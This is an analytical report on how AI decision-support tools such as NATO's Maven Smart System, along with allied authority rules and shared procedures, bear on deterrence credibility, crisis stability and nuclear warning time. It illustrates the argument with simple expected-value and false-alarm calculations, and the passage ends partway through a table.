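# How AI decision support and shared allied procedures affect deterrence and crisis stability

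## What are deterrence, crisis stability and AI decision support?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Military alliances exist largely for that purpose, and their members now use AI to sort intelligence, warn of attack, pick targets and propose courses of action. Some allies are beginning to agree on standardised procedures that set out what the AI does, what a person must check, who may approve an action and how to stop it. Common procedures help each ally know what to expect of the others in a crisis. An adversary may learn this too. A rival that understands how the alliance decides is less likely to misread it and go to war by mistake, but it can also look for points where the alliance is slow or easy to fool. Schelling (1960) described a similar dilemma in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a founding text of deterrence theory,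 noting that proving one can carry out a threat may mean giving the enemy information that helps defeat the threat. For example, a government that stations troops in a disputed area to show it would fight there also shows the enemy where they are.

### Deterrence and credibility

Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by putting enough troops in its path. Deterrence by punishment threatens a wider penalty, such as nuclear escalation or severe economic sanctions, whatever happens on the ground. According to *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021), a RAND analyst's survey of the field, most classic studies conclude that denial is more reliable. An attacker can see the troops, but can only guess whether the defender will carry out a punishment that invites further escalation. Denial can work even if the defender couldn't win outright, because forces too weak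 to hold their ground can still prevent a quick seizure with few losses. NATO deterred larger Soviet armies in roughly this way for much of the Cold War.

Extended deterrence is a state's promise to defend an ally, meant to deter attacks on that ally. It is harder than deterring attacks on the state itself, partly because of distance and partly because a state's threat to fight for its own territory is easier to believe. Cold War strategists argued for decades over whether an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris. The North Atlantic Treaty did not settle the question, because Article 5 commits each member to "such action as it deems necessary". Mazarr describes this wording as a compromise between European governments, which wanted something close to an automatic response, and a US Congress that wanted to keep its war powers. Any common procedure for AI would therefore operate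 within a commitment that leaves each government some freedom to decide how to respond.

A threat is credible when the opponent believes that the defender has both the capability and the will to carry it out. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) points out that threats are inherently hard to believe because carrying them out usually harms the threatener too. It lists four remedies: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (Freedman, 2021) holds that deterrence works best with unambiguous red lines that a state has established over time and tied to its vital interests, although an opponent can also learn from a precise line how far it can go.

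### The deterrence inequality

A little algebra shows how much credibility a threat needs. Suppose an attacker gains G if the attack goes unanswered and loses L if the defender answers it. Let r be the probability of a response, as the attacker estimates it. The expected value of attacking is then

(1 − r)G − rL

and the value of holding back is zero. Attacking stops being worthwhile when the first quantity is zero or less, which happens when

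r ≥ G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. At 0.2, the attacker expects to gain 8 and lose 8, so it is indifferent. Schelling derived the same condition with the gain set to 1 and the loss set to X, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + X). In this example, X is L/G, or 4.

A threat can work even if the attacker thinks it will probably not be carried out. Denial and punishment both lower the value of r needed to deter an attack. If better defences cut the attacker's prize from 10 to 5, r need only reach about 0.11. Doubling the loss from 40 to 80 has the same effect, since only the ratio of prize to loss matters. A common allied procedure would mostly affect r, the attacker's estimate of the probability that the allies will recognise the attack, agree on what it is and respond in time. Small changes in r can reverse the attacker's calculation. At r = 0.25, the attacker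 expects to lose 2.5. If the attacker studies the procedure, finds a way to delay recognition and lowers r to 0.15, the attacker expects to gain 2.5.

The formula assumes that the attacker loses nothing by holding back, which is often false. If the attacker would lose S by doing nothing, the threshold rises to (G + S)/(G + L). With S = 20 it is 0.6. At S = 40 only a certain response deters, and above 40 no response does. This is one way to read Japan's decision for war in 1941, which Mazarr attributes to leaders who believed they otherwise faced national ruin and convinced themselves that they could win. Mazarr concludes that states with motives this strong can become almost immune to deterrence, and that threats usually need some reassurance alongside them. Decision procedures, with or without AI, do little to change S.

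### Crisis stability and escalation

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that waiting will be fatal, though war is still possible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses the related term "strategic stability" for a balance in which war happens only if someone deliberately chooses it. In such a balance, two sides that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to pre-empt, even during a crisis.

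A state can still feel pressure to strike first even when both sides can retaliate terribly after being hit. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) explains that if striking first carries some advantage and war looks likely enough, a first strike can seem the least bad option. Suppose a state loses 60 in a war if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If it puts the chance of an enemy strike at p, its expected loss from waiting is 100p, so striking looks better once p exceeds 0.6. If striking first reduces the loss by only 5 instead of 40, p must exceed 0.95. But p depends on what the enemy fears, and the enemy is making the same calculation. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether these compounding fears could multiply a modest initial probability of attack, even between two rational players.

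*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sets out the three kinds of escalation that writers on the subject usually distinguish. Deliberate escalation is a rise in violence that a state intends. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state's deliberate act affects its opponent in a way the state did not foresee, typically by crossing a threshold that matters to the opponent. Accidental escalation comes from a mistake or an unauthorised action. For example, a state may launch a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, intending only to hamper the conventional ones. If the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack, the escalation is inadvertent. If instead the satellite's warning software malfunctions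 and reports missiles that do not exist, any escalation that follows is accidental.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Threatening all-out war over a limited attack runs straight into the problem of credibility, since carrying out the threat would ruin both sides. Schelling's answer was that a state can threaten a *risk* of all-out war. It does not have to convince anyone that it would coolly choose catastrophe. It only has to take part in a situation that might get out of hand, where the final outcome is partly beyond its control. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The chance can come from an accident, a false alarm, a third party, panic, or what Schelling called "imperfection in the machinery of decision". (Schelling's phrase for the result, "inadvertent war", covers both the inadvertent and the accidental kinds of escalation above.)

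Limited war causes direct losses in casualties and territory, and it also raises the probability of general war for both sides. Schelling compared Western forces in Europe to a row of trip wires. None was certain to set off a general war, but each was more likely to do so than the one before it as the enemy advanced. If the enemy advances despite a 5% risk of general war, the defender still has a 95% chance of avoiding one. By the inequality, a 5% risk deters any attacker whose loss in a general war would be at least nineteen times the value of the prize. The threat remains credible even if it fails once, because an attacker who escapes general war has little reason to think the next risk is smaller, like someone who survives a round of Russian roulette.

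AI is relevant here as part of the decision-making process. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) argues that faster operations, shorter deliberation, false information and vulnerable networks add more chance to a crisis than leaders can exploit, so the dangers outweigh any likely bargaining benefit. Johnson acknowledges that the argument is mostly deductive, as Schelling's was, because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation to test it against.

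### AI decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces forms of decision-support software back to the 1970s. Early versions followed hand-written decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. The paper describes the software's uses in terms of a standard military model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act. In the first two stages, the software recognises objects in images, transcribes and translates intercepted speech, and combines reports from many sensors into one picture. In the third, it can generate and rank possible courses of action.

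Chernavskikh and Palayer sort the functions of AI decision support into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. If vehicles gathered near an ally's border, a descriptive system would put satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted radio traffic on one map. A predictive system would estimate when the vehicles could cross, and a prescriptive one would propose responses, such as moving a brigade or putting air defences on alert. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect prediction to work well when physics determines the outcome, such as where a missile will land, and less well when it has to infer intentions from behaviour. In a deterrence crisis, leaders usually most want to know the other side's intentions. Even a purely descriptive display can push a reader towards an escalatory conclusion through the information it shows first.

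Existing AI decision support systems range from tools that alert users to events to tools that suggest targets. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and alerts users when conditions they have set occur. According to journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender system scores individuals on their phone records, online connections and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, nominates buildings and infrastructure as targets. Israel says a human operator must approve every strike.

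That approval separates target nomination from an autonomous weapon, which Wood and colleagues define as a system that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. The distinction is not always sharp. Some Ukrainian drones are launched by a person but carry a module that completes the attack if jamming cuts the link to the operator.

Authority rules state which actions a system may take alone and which need a person's approval. Under one common rule, a person must approve each action. Under another, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can veto. Military writers often call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and official statements about "human control" can blur the difference between them. If the person doesn't respond, perhaps because a radio link has failed or too many alerts have arrived at once, the action stops under an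 approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. A weapon that fires because its supervisor didn't respond has had no human input at the moment of firing, so it counts as autonomous even though someone was watching.

### Why deterrence and crisis stability can pull apart

Moving from approval to veto can improve deterrence but weaken crisis stability. Suppose an alliance makes this change to its air defences. An attacker can no longer hope to prevent a response by jamming the link to headquarters, so r goes up and deterrence improves. But a misread radar track that an officer would have rejected may now end in a launch.

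Schelling put this trade-off into algebra with the example of a watchdog. A dog fierce enough to keep out trespassers may also bite innocent passers-by, and Schelling assumed that the two tendencies rise together. Let π be the probability that the defender carries out the threat after an attack (r is the attacker's estimate of π), and let aπ be the probability that the threat goes off by mistake. Score successful deterrence as 1 for the defender, an unanswered attack as 0, and a threat carried out as −Y. The threat is then worth making only if

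1/(1 + X) < π < 1/[a(1 + Y)].

The lower limit is the deterrence threshold. Above the upper limit, the harm to the defender from accidents outweighs the benefit of deterrence. With the threshold still at 0.2, Y at 9 and a at 0.25, the upper limit is 0.4, so any π between 0.2 and 0.4 is strong enough to deter and safe enough to make. If a rises to 0.6, the upper limit drops to about 0.17, and every threat strong enough to deter is too dangerous to make.

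Automatic nuclear retaliation is the extreme case. It is more believable than a human decision to retaliate but, as Johnson argues, more exposed to accident. Conventional forces can create similar risks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how the fear of losing a fast conventional war could push nuclear-armed states towards pre-delegation, which authorises commanders in advance to act without asking superiors, or towards launching on warning, before an incoming attack has landed. Either step makes retaliation harder to prevent and leaves less chance to catch an error. The danger can also arise without a malfunction. Mazarr warns that forces deployed to deter can convince the other side that an attack is coming, which raises p in the earlier example and with it the temptation to strike first.

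The two goals do not always conflict. Anything that lowers a while leaving π alone, such as checking an alert against a second, independent sensor, makes a crisis safer without weakening deterrence, provided the check is quick enough. The works above offer no direct evidence on whether a common allied procedure does this. Schelling analysed threats between two players, and the recent works discuss military AI in general, not standardisation among allies. Their reasoning suggests two effects to look for when several countries adopt the same rule: a well-designed check lowers a for all of them, and a fault in their shared software can raise a for all of them on the same day.

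## Which systems and procedures do allies already share?

NATO's headquarters now share the Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support software platform that began as an American system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, the platform had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and perhaps 80,000 a year later, if Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months.

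### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven first gathers drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents and displays them on one map. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Before Maven, analysts moved between systems that could not exchange data, and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that analysts had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

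Computer-vision models then scan the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst checks the label. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software passes the request up the chain of command for approval (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). If the commander approves, the order goes to a firing unit, and analysts later use the same platform to judge the damage.

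Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the longer process these steps belong to. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners write a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for individual units. Maven shortens several of these stages, but Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target.

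Since late 2024, users have also been able to question the system in ordinary language through Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Defense One describes it as an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets and rank them by strategic importance.

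### Twenty people against two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In a study of the corps, Probasco reports that it matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the Iraq war, widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had the help of more than 2,000.

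The corps fired at practice targets in an exercise, whereas the Iraq cell fought a war against an enemy that could hide and move. The count of 20 also covers only the targeting cell, not the engineers from at least 21 companies who supported it. The figure is good evidence that software can take over much of the routine work of a targeting staff. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, and a smaller staff has fewer people to notice a mistake.

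Army leaders hope to go further and have units make 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 divided that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare also reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

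Admiral Brad Cooper, the campaign's commander, was less specific. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he credited unnamed AI tools with turning hours or days of work into seconds, and insisted that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. The pace of the strikes is therefore much better documented than Maven's contribution to it.

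On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven moves targets along faster than people can verify them. Officials quoted by the *New York Times* thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error. Both explanations could be partly right. An old database error reached the strike order because no later check caught it, and faster work leaves less time for checking. If several allies had drawn on that database, they would all have inherited the error. This would be a common failure, in which one fault affects every user of a shared system, dataset or procedure.

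The staffing comparison and the Iran campaign both involve one country using its own system. They are evidence about AI decision support in general, but they are relevant to standardisation only to the extent that allies adopt the same platform and use it in the same way.

### What NATO bought

On 25 March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's information technology, completed the purchase of a version called MSS NATO. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the system is for Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for NATO's military operations and has its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. NCIA lists the system's purposes as combining intelligence, targeting, following events on the battlefield, planning and speeding up decisions. The purchase took six months from stated requirement to acquisition,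 among the fastest in NATO's history.

NATO's Maven Smart System reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and NATO's security board cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network. The milestone means that the software met Allied Command Operations' requirements, but it does not show that officers make better decisions with it. The announcement describes only one test, from the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, which concerned automating the exercise script and the opposing force's moves.

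NATO's Maven system has more than 10,000 users, according to Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven team. He gave the figure in *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an interview with the magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association. Janes reported that the first headquarters to have the system included SHAPE and the joint force command at Brunssum in the Netherlands. It quoted a vice admiral who said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". The system is now due to spread to all of Allied Command Operations' subordinate headquarters.

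### Data formats and networks

Allies can standardise data formats and networks, software platforms, authority rules and staff procedures, and they can agree on any of these without agreeing on the rest. Suppose an Estonian radar picks up vehicles approaching the border. A NATO headquarters can use the track only if its computers can read the format and the network lets the data through. Shared software gives officers in both places the same map and perhaps the same suggested responses. Authority rules settle who may order a response, and staff procedures set out what someone must check first.

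Allies' oldest and most formal agreements are on data. NATO standardisation agreements, or STANAGs, commit members to common standards for items ranging from ammunition to message formats. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's Maven complies with STANAGs 4774 and 4778. STANAG 4774 sets a common format for labels that state how sensitive data is and who may see it. STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind each label to its data so that they stay together.

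NATO and its members also connect their networks, a practice that grew out of the war in Afghanistan. NCIA describes the 2026 exercise Steadfast Cobalt as the fourth phase in expanding a mission network built for collective defence, and says it tests whether NATO's and members' systems work together. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, head of AI on NATO's Maven team, says this kind of networking has taken a decade of "really hard progress".

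Each government still decides what data to release and on what conditions. Lubecke gives the example of a country supplying a commercial satellite image marked "not for targeting". Previously, staff had to remember the restriction. In Maven, a tag in the image's data can keep the image off the targeting screens. The common format makes national rules easier to enforce, so standardising data does not necessarily mean giving up national control.

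### Shared software and models

NATO headquarters share Maven, but not all member states' armed forces use it. Poland signed its own contract in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The deal is worth about $300 million and covers every branch of the Polish armed forces, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*. Germany's armed forces have chosen not to use the software, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Palantir versichert Europa*. France tested a rival system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise, and the Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*.

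Europeans worry mainly about depending on an American supplier at a time of tension with Washington. Palantir denies that it or the US government could switch off NATO's system. David, the programme's director, says that NATO holds the data on its own servers and controls every software update. Both Palantir and David have an interest in the system's success, and their assurances leave open how long NATO could keep it useful without Palantir's engineers.

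Even allies that share the Maven platform may use different AI models. The American version relied on Anthropic's Claude for its language functions until early 2026, when the Pentagon barred the company after a dispute and turned to other suppliers. NATO's version can run any model, and its announcement names ones from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. An American headquarters and a NATO one could therefore ask Maven the same question and receive different advice. A flaw in one model is thus less likely to mislead everyone at once, but allies using the same software may still assess a crisis differently.

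### Authority rules

The United States sets its rules on human authority over weapons in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains the directive's three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can engage targets unless the operator vetoes it, and an autonomous weapon needs no supervisor. According to a U.S. Department of Defense summary, weapons must also perform reliably under realistic conditions and let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

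The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The limits of a target group are also unclear. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear under the directive whether the drones may search for and attack them one by one.

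A weapon's category also depends on how its owner chooses to use it. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission with a person only supervising. In 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. Two allies could buy the same drone and set different rules about what it may do without human approval.

Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, or JSP 936, which covers AI across defence and not only in weapons. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published a 2026 article that compares its wording with the American directive and NATO's AI principles:

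| Document | Whom it covers | Wording on the human role |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | US armed forces | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| JSP 936 (2024) | UK defence | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO's principles (2021, revised 2024) | All members | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |

The article treats these formulas as closely related. All three are based on the same law of armed conflict, which requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. They differ in the procedures, training and record-keeping they imply.

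NATO has six AI principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* points out that each principle needs detailed guidance and that the alliance has no way to enforce AI standards. Allies already share a targeting doctrine and a catalogue of rules of engagement, both older than Maven. Members approve a set of rules for each operation and can attach national restrictions. The public documents contain no shared rule for when an AI system may act alone and when it must wait for a person.

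American rules may be changing. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a bill in Congress would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law. Either step could change what allies can expect of American forces without the allies having any say.

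Allies can share control of a system without sharing authority over its use, and this is clearest at sea. AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, runs a series of exercises called Maritime Big Play. In earlier rounds, the three navies showed they could control one another's uncrewed craft. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026) describes the February 2026 round, in which more than 200 people tested about 30 autonomous systems off Australia's east coast and carried out a live strike with a one-way attack drone. The programme is now moving towards common command software.

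Each country still keeps its own rules on when such a craft may fire, when it must ask permission and when it must stop. According to an opinion article in Global Security Review, one ally's system might attack a contact that another's would leave alone, and an adversary could find the difference by probing. The article gives no example of such a clash. The problem is real, though, because a Maritime Big Play operator can steer another navy's vessel without the three governments having agreed what that vessel may do on its own.

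### Checking and approving advice

Authority rules specify who decides, but not what that person should verify when the recommendation comes from software. There is little public information about how allies handle this. NATO's two announcements about Maven, in 2025 and 2026, do not specify what an officer must check before accepting the system's advice.

The Cove describes a scenario in which an Australian commander in a coalition headquarters has 90 seconds to decide on a strike recommended by an ally's AI model. The model gives a confidence score of 0.94, and the ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have studied the target for 16 hours. The legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, and has to improvise a way of checking.

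Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI requires lawful use, adherence to values and proportionate controls, but an article on an army website finds no published Australian standard for checking an AI recommendation before a commander approves it. The article proposes that units write their own. In one draft procedure, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the data source, and the commander acknowledges each before approving. Another requires a second officer to agree when the expected civilian harm passes a set level or the recommendation comes from an ally. These drafts are one contributor's suggestions for what a standardised procedure might contain, and they are not evidence that any ally has adopted one.

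The article also makes the broader claim that Australians deployed with allies in practice follow whatever standard the ally has built into its targeting tool. It offers no data for this, but the claim is plausible because Maven presents a target, a list of weapons and an approval step in a fixed order, and busy staff have reason to follow that order.

### Do authority rules really lag behind?

On the public record, allies have made more progress on common data standards and software than on common rules about authority. NATO has detailed agreements on how to label a file, but only general principles on how much a person must do before an AI system's recommendation becomes an order. In March 2026, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study conducted with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, still urged members to agree on escalation thresholds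 and on who could act without asking permission when time was short.

Allies share software less widely than they share data. NATO's headquarters share Maven, but France, Germany and the Netherlands are using or looking for something else at home. Shared rules on authority may also lag less than they appear to, because governments usually classify their rules of engagement and could have agreed on more than they have published. An adversary without access to those rules would also be unsure how much the allies have agreed on.

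Software can also spread procedures that no government has negotiated. If Poland keeps the approval steps that come with Maven, its staff may work much as American staff do, even though the two countries keep separate rules on authority. If France builds different steps into Arcadia, French officers could work through the same warning in a different order and at a different speed.

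## Does AI give leaders better warning or less time?

AI can improve warning by detecting an opponent's preparations earlier and by separating real signals from false ones. It can also speed up both sides' forces, which leaves leaders less time to use the warning. Most research on this trade-off concerns nuclear weapons, where deadlines are shortest and mistakes do the most harm. Nearly all of it covers AI in general rather than procedures that allies share.

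Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack and transmit orders about nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of the American system, puts the warning of an intercontinental missile attack at 15 to 30 minutes. Missiles launched from submarines or from nearby may give only a few minutes. In that time, American officials first confer to assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow firmer, they confer again to confirm the details and choose a response, then once more to send the orders.

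Suppose missiles take 25 minutes to arrive, officials need 6 minutes to analyse the warning, and an order takes 7 minutes to reach the forces. The president then has 12 minutes to decide. Software that halves the analysis time raises this to 15. But if the enemy fields missiles that arrive in 15 minutes, the president has only 5, even with the new software.

This deadline applies only to a government that wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land. One that can absorb the attack and still retaliate can wait. The United States deliberately leaves unclear which it would do. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI point out that American and Russian forces can launch within minutes, while France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows a launch and leaves more time to catch an error.

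### How AI could buy time

Computers have sorted warning data since the 1950s, when the American air defence network SAGE used them to process radar returns. Machine learning extends this work. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or pick out odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. Finding faulty sensors could be especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

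Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster detection could give leaders time to think carefully instead of making a snap judgment. Hays adds that clearer data would let more officials confer, and for longer. In the policy brief *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi (2026) mostly warns of dangers but accepts that quick analysis can leave leaders more time.

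The main obstacle to training AI warning systems is a shortage of examples. Developers can use data from test launches to train software to recognize a missile, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so they would have to rely partly on simulations. AI is also weak at inferring intentions, so it is more likely to help identify a missile than to help determine whether a country is under attack, a judgment that, as Agahi notes, depends on politics and military context.

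Earlier detection may help more before a conventional attack, which can take weeks to prepare. If software detects fuel depots and field hospitals near an ally's border a week sooner, the allies can use the extra week to consult, reinforce or negotiate. An attacker that expects this will also raise its estimate of r, the probability of a response.

### How AI could use up the time

Armed forces want AI largely so that they can act faster than the enemy. Sethi describes an attack as six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Automating these steps lets each side escalate faster and leaves less time for diplomacy. Sethi notes that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

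Better detection can also create new deadlines. If software finds a mobile missile launcher that will move within the hour, the commander must strike soon or lose the chance. This is especially dangerous with launchers such as Russia's Iskander, which can fire either nuclear or conventional missiles. A commander who hurries to destroy a conventional threat might hit part of Russia's nuclear force, which could lead to inadvertent escalation.

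Time pressure also makes warnings and advice harder to check. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that AI advice is often opaque, and that even people who fully understand a system may lack the time to assess its output. Hays warns that automation can lead crews to act before other sensors have confirmed the first signal, and compares this to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

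The 2026 campaign against Iran showed how much AI-supported forces can raise the pace of strikes, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Horowitz doubts that a faster conventional war would necessarily lead to a nuclear one, because nuclear war plans already assume that things have gone badly and that time is short. He concedes that this argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one may disable the other.

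Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide therefore depends on how they use the minutes it saves. Rival leaders could agree to use them to check warnings, but a government that does this alone may fear that its rival will use the same minutes to attack. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends measures that give both sides more time for nuclear decisions, including hotlines, advance notice of exercises, and de-alerting, which means lowering the readiness of nuclear forces so that a launch takes longer.

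### Can AI find hidden nuclear forces?

A nuclear state can wait out an unclear warning if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide much of that confidence because they are hard to find. Chernavskikh and Palayer explain how AI could weaken that confidence by combining data from many sensors, locating a launcher and passing its position to an accurate conventional missile. The launcher's owner may then feel pressure to use its weapons before it loses them, and the side with the better software may grow bolder.

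In the earlier example of crisis stability, a state preferred to strike first once it believed the chance of an enemy attack was above 60%. If better tracking halved its loss from striking first, from 60 to 30, that threshold would fall to 30%.

But a disarming strike is much harder than tracking. Horowitz points out that the attacker would need to follow every launcher at once, send the positions to its forces and hit the launchers before they moved. Underwater drones have limited power and difficulty communicating, and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure for now, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

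A rough calculation shows why having many launchers helps. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all of them is about 60% if there are 10 launchers (0.95¹⁰), but only 0.6% if there are 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰). In practice the attempts might not be independent. If every strike relied on one tracking network, all the launchers would be at greater risk whenever that network worked well.

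Sethi finds it reassuring that no attacker can ever be sure of a disarming strike. That doubt gives an attacker reason to hold back, but a defender who is unsure of surviving has reason to launch early. Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND report which argued that AI could be destabilising because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty". A state may also fear that an enemy could forge its leader's orders or break the codes that protect them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fears about the survival of its retaliatory forces and about falling behind technologically could push a state towards launching on warning.

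Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones to attack Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar provides some evidence of how nuclear states react when such weapons threaten their forces. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not respond to these strikes with nuclear weapons. The strikes left most of Russia's arsenal intact, so they provide little evidence of how a state would react if it feared losing nearly all of its arsenal.

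Horowitz predicts that the more states trust their ability to retaliate, the fewer risks they will take with AI. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders rarely want to give up control over escalation. The prediction fits the American decision to keep a crew aboard the B-21 bomber and Russia's interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Those are only two cases, and Horowitz acknowledges there is too little evidence to settle the argument.

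### What is one alarm worth?

Even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms if attacks are very rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and the system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. Over 10 million days there would be 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and give 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack.

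A second system with the same error rates, but whose errors were independent of the first's, would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks and repeat only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms. If both systems raised an alarm, the chance of attack would therefore be about 99%. If the second system made the same errors as the first, its alarm would add no information and the chance would stay at 9%.

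Most real systems would fall between these extremes. The table shows what happens if a shared fault makes the second system repeat some fraction of the first one's false alarms.

| False alarms repeated because of a common fault | Chance of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
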